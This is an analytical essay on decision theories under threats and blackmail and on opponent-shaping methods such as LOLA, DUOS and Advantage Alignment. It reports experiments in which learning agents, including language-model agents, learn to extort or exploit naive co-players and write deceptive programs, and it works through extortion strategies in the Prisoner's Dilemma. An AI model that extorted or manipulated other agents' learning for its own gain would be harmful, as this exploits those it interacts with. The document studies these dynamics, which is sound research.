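Updateless causal decision theory gets this right because it intervenes on the rule. Updateless evidential decision theory conditions on the rule, and across all shopkeepers, those who refuse receive fewer threats. It may therefore recommend refusing, unless B has already taken its own age into account. MacDermott and colleagues suggest that updateless evidential decision theory is probably an adequate substitute for functional decision theory, since the two seem to differ only on problems that many philosophers consider badly defined. The shopkeeper case is ordinary, which gives some reason to doubt this.

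Neal (2026) argues in *When to Take One Box, When to Take Two* that any Newcomb problem we could stage today is of this statistical kind. The predictor would rely on patterns in people's histories and characteristics, and would fix the contents of the boxes before the person began to deliberate. Neal concludes that a person in such a problem should take both boxes.

In Neal's view, a near-perfect predictor would have to simulate the person's thoughts. If a simulation of a mind is conscious, the person cannot tell whether they are the real participant or the simulated one. If they are the simulation, their choice physically causes the real box to be full or empty. Under causal decision theory, the person should then take one box, and the argument does not rely on logical dependence.

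The same reasoning makes a causal B refuse some threats. Suppose A predicts by simulating B receiving the threat, and B, seeing a threat, thinks it is equally likely to be the simulation or the real B. Suppose also that B cares only about what the real B loses, and expects its other copy to pay. If it pays, the real B loses 3 either way. If it refuses, the real B loses nothing if this is the simulation and 5 if it isn't, an average of 2.5. *Can CDT rationalise the ex ante optimal policy via modified anthropics?* (2024) raises the possibility that an agent should think it might be the prediction even when the predictor has not literally simulated it. That would extend the argument to many more predictors, but if A has only described B in a few notes, it is much harder to say why B should think it might be the prediction.

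### Two graphs for twins

In the Twin Prisoner's Dilemma, two agents with identical source code choose separately, without communicating or receiving a prediction of the other's choice. Each gets 2 if both cooperate and 1 if both defect. If only one defects, it gets 3 and the other gets 0. Both agents know that their code will produce the same decision rule in each of them, but they can find out what the rule does only by deciding.

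MacDermott and colleagues draw this in two ways. In one graph the source code S is a common cause of both rules:

Π_D ← S → Π_T

where Π_T is the twin's rule. In the other, an arrow runs from the agent's own rule to the twin's:

Π_D → Π_T

The graphs differ because they give different meanings to "changing the agent's rule". This can mean altering what the code has produced in this agent, which would leave the twin unchanged, or altering what the code produces wherever it runs, which would change the twin too. MacDermott and colleagues call the first notion of causality physical and the second logical.

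A causal agent uses the first graph. If the twin cooperates with probability p, cooperating is worth 2p and defecting is worth 2p + 1, so the agent defects. An updateless causal agent also defects, because the twin's rule is not downstream of its own. An evidential agent cooperates whichever graph it uses, because cooperating is good evidence that the twin will cooperate. A functional agent uses the second graph and also cooperates. An agent that chooses a rule instead of an act will therefore cooperate with its twin only if it also treats the twin's rule as varying with its own.

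This matters for threats when the threatener works from old information. In a variant Soares and Fallenstein call Retro Blackmail, the researcher has a copy of the system's original code. The system can modify itself after the researcher obtains the copy but before the researcher decides whether to release the virus. The system cannot physically alter the copy, so the original code is a common cause, as it is for the twins. A causal agent pays, and so does any agent it would choose to become, including an updateless causal one. A functional agent refuses because it reasons that the researcher's copy will reach the same conclusion it does.

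### A threat with no message

This case also removes the message. B decides whether to send A money, and A, without seeing what B did, decides whether to punish B. Each knows the other's code well enough to work out how the other decides. Suppose A's rule is to punish B if A predicts a refusal and spare B if A predicts a payment, and A's predictions again have accuracy r.

If B pays, it loses 3 and is mistakenly punished with probability 1 − r, so its expected loss is 3 + 5(1 − r). If B refuses, its expected loss is 5r. At r = 0.9 these losses are 3.5 and 4.5. Paying is better whenever r is above 0.8, which agrees with the earlier condition that A must punish refusals more often than payments by at least 60 percentage points.

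A now benefits from predicting accurately. The situation has the form of Newcomb's problem, with B's money as the small prize. A causal B reasons that A's prediction is already settled and that paying would only cost it 3, so it refuses. An evidential B pays, and so does a functional B that takes A's rule as given. Causal decision theory gave in to the threat with a letter but is immune to the threat without one, so functional agents are not simply harder to threaten.

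A's rule matters to B's choice here in the sense that B has worked it out and taken it into account. If someone secretly altered A's rule, though, B's conclusions about A would not change, because no information passes from A to B. So there is no arrow from Π_A to Π_B under physical interventions. B's model of A matches A only because both derive from the same code or the same facts. The arrow appears only if we imagine A's code producing a different output everywhere it is computed, including in B's reasoning about it.

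### Whether logical dependence is influence

Yudkowsky and Soares defend the second kind of arrow with the example of two calculators on opposite sides of the world, both working out 6288 + 1048. Neither affects the other, but it makes no sense to imagine one correctly giving a different answer while the other stays the same. They call this relation subjunctive dependence and treat physical causation as a special case of it. If the calculators were both pink, that would be a mere correlation, because repainting one would leave the other pink. *Cheating Death in Damascus* (Levinstein and Soares, 2020) relies on the same notion.

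Neal rejects the whole line of thought and defends defection in the Prisoner's Dilemma. On Neal's view, a player's choice does not affect what the other player does, and the resemblance between two people gives neither any control over the other.

A program has only one correct output for a given input, which both sides recognise as a difficulty. Asking what would happen if it produced another is like asking what would happen if 6288 + 1048 were 3159. Philosophers call such questions counterpossibles. In *Counterpossibles, Functional Decision Theory, and Artificial Agents*, Kocurek points out that the functional theory needs an account of them and that its proponents admit they have no satisfactory one. Yudkowsky and Soares reply that mathematicians reason comfortably about unproved statements that may turn out to be impossible, so the obstacle is technical. They also say that working out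 the structure of these dependencies from observation and experiment is perhaps the largest open problem for their theory.

Soares and Fallenstein describe a procedure that runs into the technical obstacle. It searches for proofs of the form "if the program chooses this, the result is that", and picks the choice with the best provable result. It correctly refuses to pay in Retro Blackmail, but it can fail when the program always chooses the worst of three options. "The program chooses the middle option" is then false, and in ordinary logic a false statement implies anything, so the procedure can prove that the middle option would bring the highest payoff and recommend it over the option that really does.

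MacDermott and colleagues acknowledge that although their graphs can represent a logical intervention, the notion is not formal enough to say how to determine its effects, even in principle. For the physical graph, they can describe an experiment in which researchers randomly assign decision rules to similar agents and record what happens. They know of no equivalent experiment for the logical graph.

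If the twins are exact copies, a programmer can instead edit the source code before anyone copies it and see how both twins change. This is a physical intervention on S, and it gives the result that the functional agent imagines. The method fails when two people have written different programs that compute the same thing, or when a predictor has only a rough model of the agent. Soares and Fallenstein ask how a graph should handle an opponent that does the same as the agent 80 per cent of the time, or one that runs the same algorithm in an unfamiliar programming language.

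The arrow between the twins' rules represents an assumption about what the agent should hold fixed when it deliberates. A modeller can use the arrow to work out what a functional agent will do, but this does not show that one twin influences the other. Kenton and colleagues require a clear way to set and measure every variable in a mechanised graph, and by that standard the arrow is not yet a causal claim.

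### When each agent predicts the other

So far, one agent's decision rule has been fixed and the other agent has responded to it. If both agents respond to each other's rules, the mechanism nodes form a cycle. Drawing predictions as dependent on rules does not remove the cycle, because the rules themselves depend on each other.

Suppose A threatens B if and only if it expects B to pay, and B adopts a rule of paying if and only if it expects A to threaten. Two outcomes are consistent with accurate prediction, one where A threatens and B pays, and one where A makes no threat and B would have refused. The graph does not determine which occurs. If B instead adopts a rule of paying if and only if it expects A not to threaten, no outcome is consistent unless the agents can randomise, so without randomisation at least one agent must predict the other wrongly.

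An agent can escape the cycle by ceasing to respond to the other agent. Soares and Fallenstein describe a game in which a person and a program each write down a whole number from 0 to 10. If the numbers add up to 10 or less, each player receives its own number in dollars. Otherwise, neither gets anything. The program can simulate the person perfectly. Knowing this, the person writes 9, and the program predicts this and writes 1. The better predictor does worse because only its number depends on the other player's.

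A threatener can use the same method. At r = 0.9, an A that threatens only predicted payers gains nothing from an updateless B and occasionally takes a loss. If A's accuracy fell to 0.6, the same B would adopt a rule of paying, and A would make 1.8 on average. If A ignored its predictions and always threatened B, B's rule would not affect whether it was threatened, so B would pay every time and A would get 3. Yudkowsky and Soares claim that functional agents resist extortion, but the blackmailer in their example takes the prediction into account, which makes resisting easy.

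How B should respond depends on what kinds of threatener it expects. Suppose a proportion w of them threaten everyone, the rest predict B's response with 90 per cent accuracy, and B cannot tell them apart. B loses 2.7 + 0.3w on average if its rule is to pay, and 0.5 + 4.5w if its rule is to refuse, so refusing is better if w is below about 52 per cent. An updateless agent makes this calculation using the beliefs it had before seeing any threat, so two such agents with different starting beliefs may misjudge each other. For example, suppose B thinks w is low and adopts a rule of refusing, but A thinks B expects w to be high. A then threatens, B refuses, and the payoffs are (−1, −5).

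If B can recognise the indiscriminate threateners, it could pay them and refuse the others. But then every threatener has a reason to become indiscriminate, and the commitment race begins again. Each side tries to be the one whose rule the other has to predict.

B can make threats unprofitable without refusing every time. If B pays with probability x, an A that always threatens gets 3x − (1 − x) = 4x − 1 on average, which is negative when x is below 25 per cent. If B pays slightly less often than that, A has no incentive to threaten. If A threatens anyway, B loses about 4.5 on average, compared with 5 if it always refuses. That is still about 1.5 more than B would lose by always paying, and the extra loss benefits B only if A took B's rule into account when choosing its own.

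## Looking for this kind of influence in learning systems

Many AI systems learn their decision rules gradually, by trial and error. When two such systems, A and B, learn together, each one's behaviour is part of the other's training data, so A's behaviour can change the rule B learns. Researchers call this opponent shaping when A's own learning takes the effect into account. Experimenters can rerun these systems with one part changed, which they can't do with people.

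### Looking one learning step ahead

Suppose a number θ_A fixes A's rule, θ_B fixes B's, and V_A and V_B are the expected payoffs. A naive learner treats the other agent's rule as fixed and moves its own rule in whichever direction raises its payoff:

θ_A ← θ_A + δ ∂V_A/∂θ_A

Here δ is the size of A's learning step. If B learns in the same way with step size η, its next step is η ∂V_B/∂θ_B. Foerster, Chen and colleagues (2017), in *Learning with Opponent-Learning Awareness*, introduced a learner called LOLA that maximises its payoff after B has taken that step:

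V_A(θ_A, θ_B + η ∂V_B/∂θ_B)

B's step depends on θ_A, because what B learns depends on how A behaves. To a first approximation, LOLA adds this term to the naive learner's gradient:

η × ∂V_A/∂θ_B × ∂²V_B/∂θ_A∂θ_B

The last factor measures how A's rule changes what B learns and corresponds to the mechanism edge Π_A → Π_B. The middle factor measures how much B's rule affects A's utility and corresponds to the rest of the path, Π_B → D_B → U_A. If either factor is zero, LOLA learns as a naive learner does.

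We can apply this to the demand example. Suppose A never punishes a payment, punishes a refusal with probability q, and faces a B that pays with probability x. A naive A changes q in proportion to −(1 − x), so it punishes less and less as long as B sometimes refuses. For LOLA the gradient is

−(1 − x) + 5η(3 + q)

where 3 + q is what A gains when B switches from refusing to paying, and 5 is the harm that makes B learn from punishment.

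In this example, q starts at 0.3, x starts at 0.5 and both step sizes are 0.1. If both agents are naive, B stops paying and A stops punishing within five steps. If A uses LOLA, q passes the threshold of 0.6 after three steps. B's chance of paying falls to 22 per cent at first, then recovers, and after ten steps B always pays.

LOLA counts only the gain from B's next learning step, so if B's step size were below about 0.03, A would start by lowering q. The leader described earlier would make the threat no matter how slowly B learned.

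Kenton and colleagues left open which agents learn to use the influence of their own decision rules. In the matching game, where A's payoff depends only on B's choice, a naive A has a gradient of zero and learns nothing. With LOLA, A's gradient is 2η, so A learns to pick 1 and B follows. But Foerster and colleagues gave LOLA this ability by writing the other agent's learning into its update. It is not yet known whether agents acquire the ability without that.

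### LOLA in the repeated Prisoner's Dilemma

Foerster and colleagues tested LOLA in an indefinitely repeated Prisoner's Dilemma. In each round, the players get −1 each if both cooperate and −2 each if both defect. If only one defects, the defector gets 0 and the cooperator gets −3. A player's rule consists of five probabilities of cooperating, one for the first round and one for each of the four possible outcomes of the previous round.

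Over 50 training runs, pairs of naive learners averaged −1.98 per round, which means they defected almost constantly. Pairs of LOLA learners averaged −1.06, and in 81 per cent of cases they learned tit-for-tat, which means cooperating first and then copying the other player's last move. According to *AI Finds A Way* (2026), a retrospective, this surprised the researchers.

A LOLA learner also outscored a naive learner when the two played each other, −1.28 to −1.54. Foerster and colleagues then tried a learner one level higher, which assumes that its opponent uses LOLA. Against LOLA it scored −1.17, lower than the −1.04 that LOLA scores against itself. So there was no reason to use a higher-level learner than LOLA in this game, at least among learners that follow gradients. Foerster and colleagues expected that other search methods might still exploit LOLA.

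LOLA assumes that its opponent is naive, which is false when two LOLA learners meet. *COLA* (2022) calls this behaviour "arrogant", because each learner computes its update as if it could shape the other without being shaped itself. Two players who both try to lead in Chicken make the same mistake. COLA looks for updates that remain correct when both sides use them. *LOQA* (2024) summarises another successor, which blends LOLA with a more stable rule that has convergence guarantees.

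### How extortion leads a learner to give in

In 2012 William Press and Freeman Dyson found a way for a player in the same game to exploit an adapting opponent without learning. They proved that a player who looks only at the previous round can force a linear relation between the two players' long-run payoffs (*Adaptive Dynamics of Extortion and Compliance*). If the strategy is extortionate, the extortioner's payoff rises by χ ≥ 1 whenever the other player's rises by 1 (*Friendly-rivalry solution to the iterated n-person public-goods game*).

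For a worked case, let mutual cooperation pay 3 each and mutual defection 1 each, with 4 for a lone defector and 0 for its victim. Cooperating then always costs a player 1 and gives the other player 3. Suppose A cooperates 60 per cent of the time after B has cooperated and never after B has defected. If B cooperates in a share y of rounds, A cooperates in a share 0.6y, and the average payoffs are:

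A: 1 − 0.6y + 3y = 1 + 2.4y

B: 1 − y + 1.8y = 1 + 0.8y

| B's rate of cooperation | A's payoff | B's payoff |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | 1.48 | 1.16 |
| 50% | 2.20 | 1.40 |
| 100% | 3.40 | 1.80 |

Each time B cooperates, it loses 1 now and gains 1.8 on average in the next round. A B that learns from its long-run payoff therefore cooperates more and more until it always does. A's gain over mutual defection is three times B's throughout, so χ is 3. With χ = 1 the rule becomes tit-for-tat.

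B gets more than it would under mutual defection, so by that baseline A has made B an offer. The word "extortion" fits only if we compare B's 1.80 with the 3 it would get from an equal partnership.

A's advantage is limited. If A returned cooperation only a third of the time, B would gain nothing by cooperating, and A's payoff could not exceed about 3.67. Two extortioners also do badly against each other, because each returns only part of the other's cooperation until neither cooperates and both get 1. This is one reason to expect that such strategies do not take over evolving populations, as *Evolution of strategies in iterated games* reports.

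### Learning to shape over many updates

Later methods drop LOLA's built-in model of the opponent. They reward an agent for its total payoff over a long period in which the opponent updates many times, and the agent must learn for itself that its behaviour affects those updates. Model-Free Opponent Shaping (M-FOS) did this in 2022. In *Multi-agent cooperation through learning-aware policy gradients* (2024), agents trained on a similar principle extorted naive learners and cooperated with each other, without being told which kind of opponent they faced.

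The newest method also learns its update rule. In *Discovering Update Rules for Opponent Shaping in General-Sum Games*, Lee, Wang and colleagues (2026) trained a network, DUOS, that adjusts an agent's policy after each match. Its only inputs are the agent's own payoffs and both players' moves. They trained it against copies of itself, naive learners, fixed strategies and opponents designed to exploit it.

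When DUOS played a naive learner in the Prisoner's Dilemma, both began by cooperating in about half of the rounds. After 50 matches of 20 rounds, the naive learner cooperated in 92.9 per cent of rounds and DUOS in 16.4 per cent. When Lee and colleagues replayed the matches with DUOS using its final policy from the start, the naive learner cooperated in only 14.1 per cent of rounds. So a sequence of DUOS's decision rules produced the cooperation, rather than any single rule. In a mechanised graph, the process that generates Π_A is therefore what influences B here.

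DUOS cooperated in 93.4 per cent of rounds against a copy of itself. In a tournament over five games, it had the highest average score, 0.815 on a scale from 0 for the worst entrant to 1 for the best. SHAPER, a successor to M-FOS, scored 0.713. But in Chicken, DUOS did not yield when SHAPER and M-FOS drove straight, so the players mostly crashed. In the Coin Game, in which players move around a grid collecting coins, DUOS learned an update almost identical to an ordinary learner's, so its good score there is not evidence of shaping.

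### Experiments with language models

Garcia Segura, Hailes and Musolesi (2025), in *Opponent Shaping in LLM Agents*, applied shaping to language models. Both players were copies of Gemma 2, a small model with about 2 billion parameters, and each chose its move by outputting a single token. The naive learner saw the last round and updated after every 20-round episode. The shaper also saw a running count of all earlier outcomes and updated only after five episodes, so its reward covered several of the opponent's updates.

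After training, each pair played 100 games. The Prisoner's Dilemma had the same payoffs as in the extortion case above, and the average payoffs per round were:

| Game | Two naive learners | Shaper | Its opponent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prisoner's Dilemma | 1.00 each | 3.96 | 0.10 |
| Matching Pennies | about 0 each | 0.99 | −0.99 |
| Chicken | 2.00 each | 2.98 | 1.01 |
| Stag Hunt | 1.30 each | 3.96 | 3.96 |

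In the Stag Hunt, where both players do best by hunting the stag together, shaping helped both. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, the shaper got more than 3.67 and the opponent got 0.10, although the opponent could have had at least 1 by always defecting. Extortion can't explain a result this extreme. A best responder would have stopped cooperating, so the shaper had exploited a flaw in how the opponent learned.

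Piche, Muqeeth and colleagues (2025), in *Learning Robust Social Strategies with Large Language Models*, found that ordinary reinforcement learning made several initially cooperative open models greedy in three social dilemmas. The greedy agents could exploit GPT-OSS-120B, a much larger model, when it ran at a low reasoning setting.

They then used a shaping method called Advantage Alignment, which reinforces actions that help the other player if the agent has been doing well lately and discourages them if it has been doing badly. The method needs the other player's rewards only during training. When a naive agent trained against a fixed copy of the resulting model, it failed to exploit the model and moved towards cooperation, so a policy can still shape a learning agent after its own training has ended.

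### A frozen policy and the process that trained it

In that last result, the influence comes from a policy that is not an agent by Kenton and colleagues' test, because only its training process adapts. If someone changed the opponent so that punishing it for defecting made it defect more, the frozen policy might keep punishing it, while retraining would produce a different policy.

Many modern systems blur this line because they adapt within a conversation or game without any change to their weights. Weis, Wołczyk and colleagues (2026), in *Multi-agent cooperation through in-context co-player inference*, studied this with small recurrent networks that predict sequences, playing 100-round Prisoner's Dilemmas:

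1. They trained an agent against many random fixed strategies. It learned to identify its opponent during the game and to settle on a best response.
2. They froze that agent's weights and trained a new agent against it. The new agent learned to extort it, by exploiting its habit of adapting.
3. They trained two such extortioners against each other. Each pushed the other towards cooperation, first within games and then in its weights.

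The third result contrasts with that of the fixed extortioners above, who end in mutual defection. These agents could still adapt, so each extortioner's pressure could change the other's behaviour. However, with a more standard learning algorithm, some pairs later fell back into defection.

The frozen agent in the second step could pass the test for agency if the change happened during a game and the agent could detect it. As with the punishing device, whether the extortioner changed that agent's decision rule depends on what the rule covers. The agent's response to the last round changed during the game, although its response to whole histories stayed the same. An experimenter who wants to switch off B's learning must therefore decide whether to stop its weight updates, erase its memory of earlier rounds, or both.

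How language models adapt in context is less clear. *Reasonably reasoning AI agents can avoid game-theoretic failures in zero-shot, provably* (2026) argues that, under certain assumptions, reasoning models eventually best respond in repeated games. *Recursive Reasoning or Statistical Extrapolation?* (2026) tested models in a repeated public goods game and found that extra context helped mainly when the history contained a clear trend. If B extrapolates trends, A may be able to influence it with a misleading run of moves, even if B never works out A's rule. A graph drawn on the assumption that B best responds would then include the correct edge, but the assumption would be false.

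### Retraining with the other agent's learning switched off

These experiments show that one learner can change another's rule. To find out whether A learned its rule because of that effect, we can combine the earlier tests into a procedure:

1. Specify how B learns: what it observes, when it updates and by how much. This is the content of the extra node r_B.
2. Train A while B learns, and record A's rule.
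3. Retrain A from the same starting point with B's learning switched off, and compare the two rules.
4. Retrain A with B learning again, but with the payoff link cut, so that B's behaviour no longer affects what A gets.

In the demand example, cutting the payoff link could mean giving A a fixed sum whether or not B pays, while punishing still costs A 1. The comparison must cover what A would do after a refusal, even if B never refuses in ordinary play. Suppose A learned to threaten B in the second step. The other two steps can then come out in four ways:

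| B's learning off | Payoff link cut | Likely explanation |
|---|---|---|
| A drops the threat | A drops the threat | A threatens because it makes B learn to pay |
| A drops the threat | A keeps the threat | A wants B's rule to change for some reason other than the payment |
| A keeps the threat | A drops the threat | B's existing rule already rewards the threat, as with the gift |
| A keeps the threat | A keeps the threat | A would punish anyway, out of interest or temper |

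The two cuts correspond to the two factors in LOLA's extra term. But LOLA can give a misleading result on this test, because it assumes that B learns and keeps assuming this after B stops. With B fixed at paying half the time, the LOLA learner from the earlier calculation keeps raising q until it punishes every refusal, losing an average of 0.5 per encounter. It would look like an agent that punishes for its own sake. The experimenter therefore also has to set LOLA's assumed η to zero, so that A's updates reflect the change in B. Methods that learn from experience how the opponent responds don't have this problem if they train for long enough.

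Too little training can hide a difference between the conditions, either because A has not yet discovered the threat or because it has not had time to drop it. The frozen B should also refuse occasionally, so that keeping the threat lowers A's reward.

Another problem is that freezing B changes the opponents A trains against. In one of Weis and colleagues' control experiments, agents that trained only against another learner, without the random strategies, ended in mutual defection. The other agent was still learning, so the lost cooperation came from a lack of variety in opponents. A better control would be to record the sequence of rules B went through in the second step and play it back to A in the third. A would then meet the same opponents in the same order but could not affect them.

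In games with several equilibria, a retraining test needs many runs from varied starting points, because a lucky start may look like influence. To check whether shaping came only from the shaper's extra information, Garcia Segura and colleagues gave an ordinary learner a count of earlier outcomes within each episode. In Chicken, this informed learner averaged 2.60 to its opponent's 1.38, which looked like shaping. But the informed learner happened to start out often going straight, while its opponent started out swerving. When the researchers changed the labels for the opponent's moves, which changed its initial habits, the informed learner got 1.00 and its opponent 3.00 in every run. A real shaper still won against that same opponent.

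Each of the experiments above carries out part of this procedure. Lee and colleagues froze the shaper's policy instead of its opponent's learning. This shows that changes in A's rule affected B, but it doesn't show why A's rule changed as it did. The effect on B is a plausible reason, because their training rewards long-run payoff, and the missing steps would test this directly.

### Agents that write and read programs

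Decision rules are easier to compare when agents write them as programs that can read each other, as in the games Tennenholtz studied. Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner (2025), in *Evaluating LLMs in Open-Source Games*, had language models write such programs, predict what other programs would do and revise their own over repeated games. Some of the programs cooperated, some maximised their own payoff, and some were deceptive.

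An agent may be able to read another agent's decision rule and still not respond to it. *The Open-Strategy Dictator Game* (2026) recounts a 2013 Prisoner's Dilemma tournament in which analysing other programs was so unreliable that the top finishers ignored their opponents' code. The next tournament let programs simulate their opponents instead. *Formalization, Transparency, and Collusion in Open-Source Game Theory* (2026) notes that two programs that ignore each other's code are in equilibrium whenever the actions they play are an equilibrium of the original game.

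Programs suit the retraining test because an experimenter can run A's program against any opponent and see what it would do after a refusal that never happens in play. The experimenter could ask a model to write A's program for the demand example under two conditions. In the first, B's author will read A's program and can still revise B's. In the second, B's program is final and sometimes refuses. If the model includes the threat only in the first condition, it is using the threat to change B's program.
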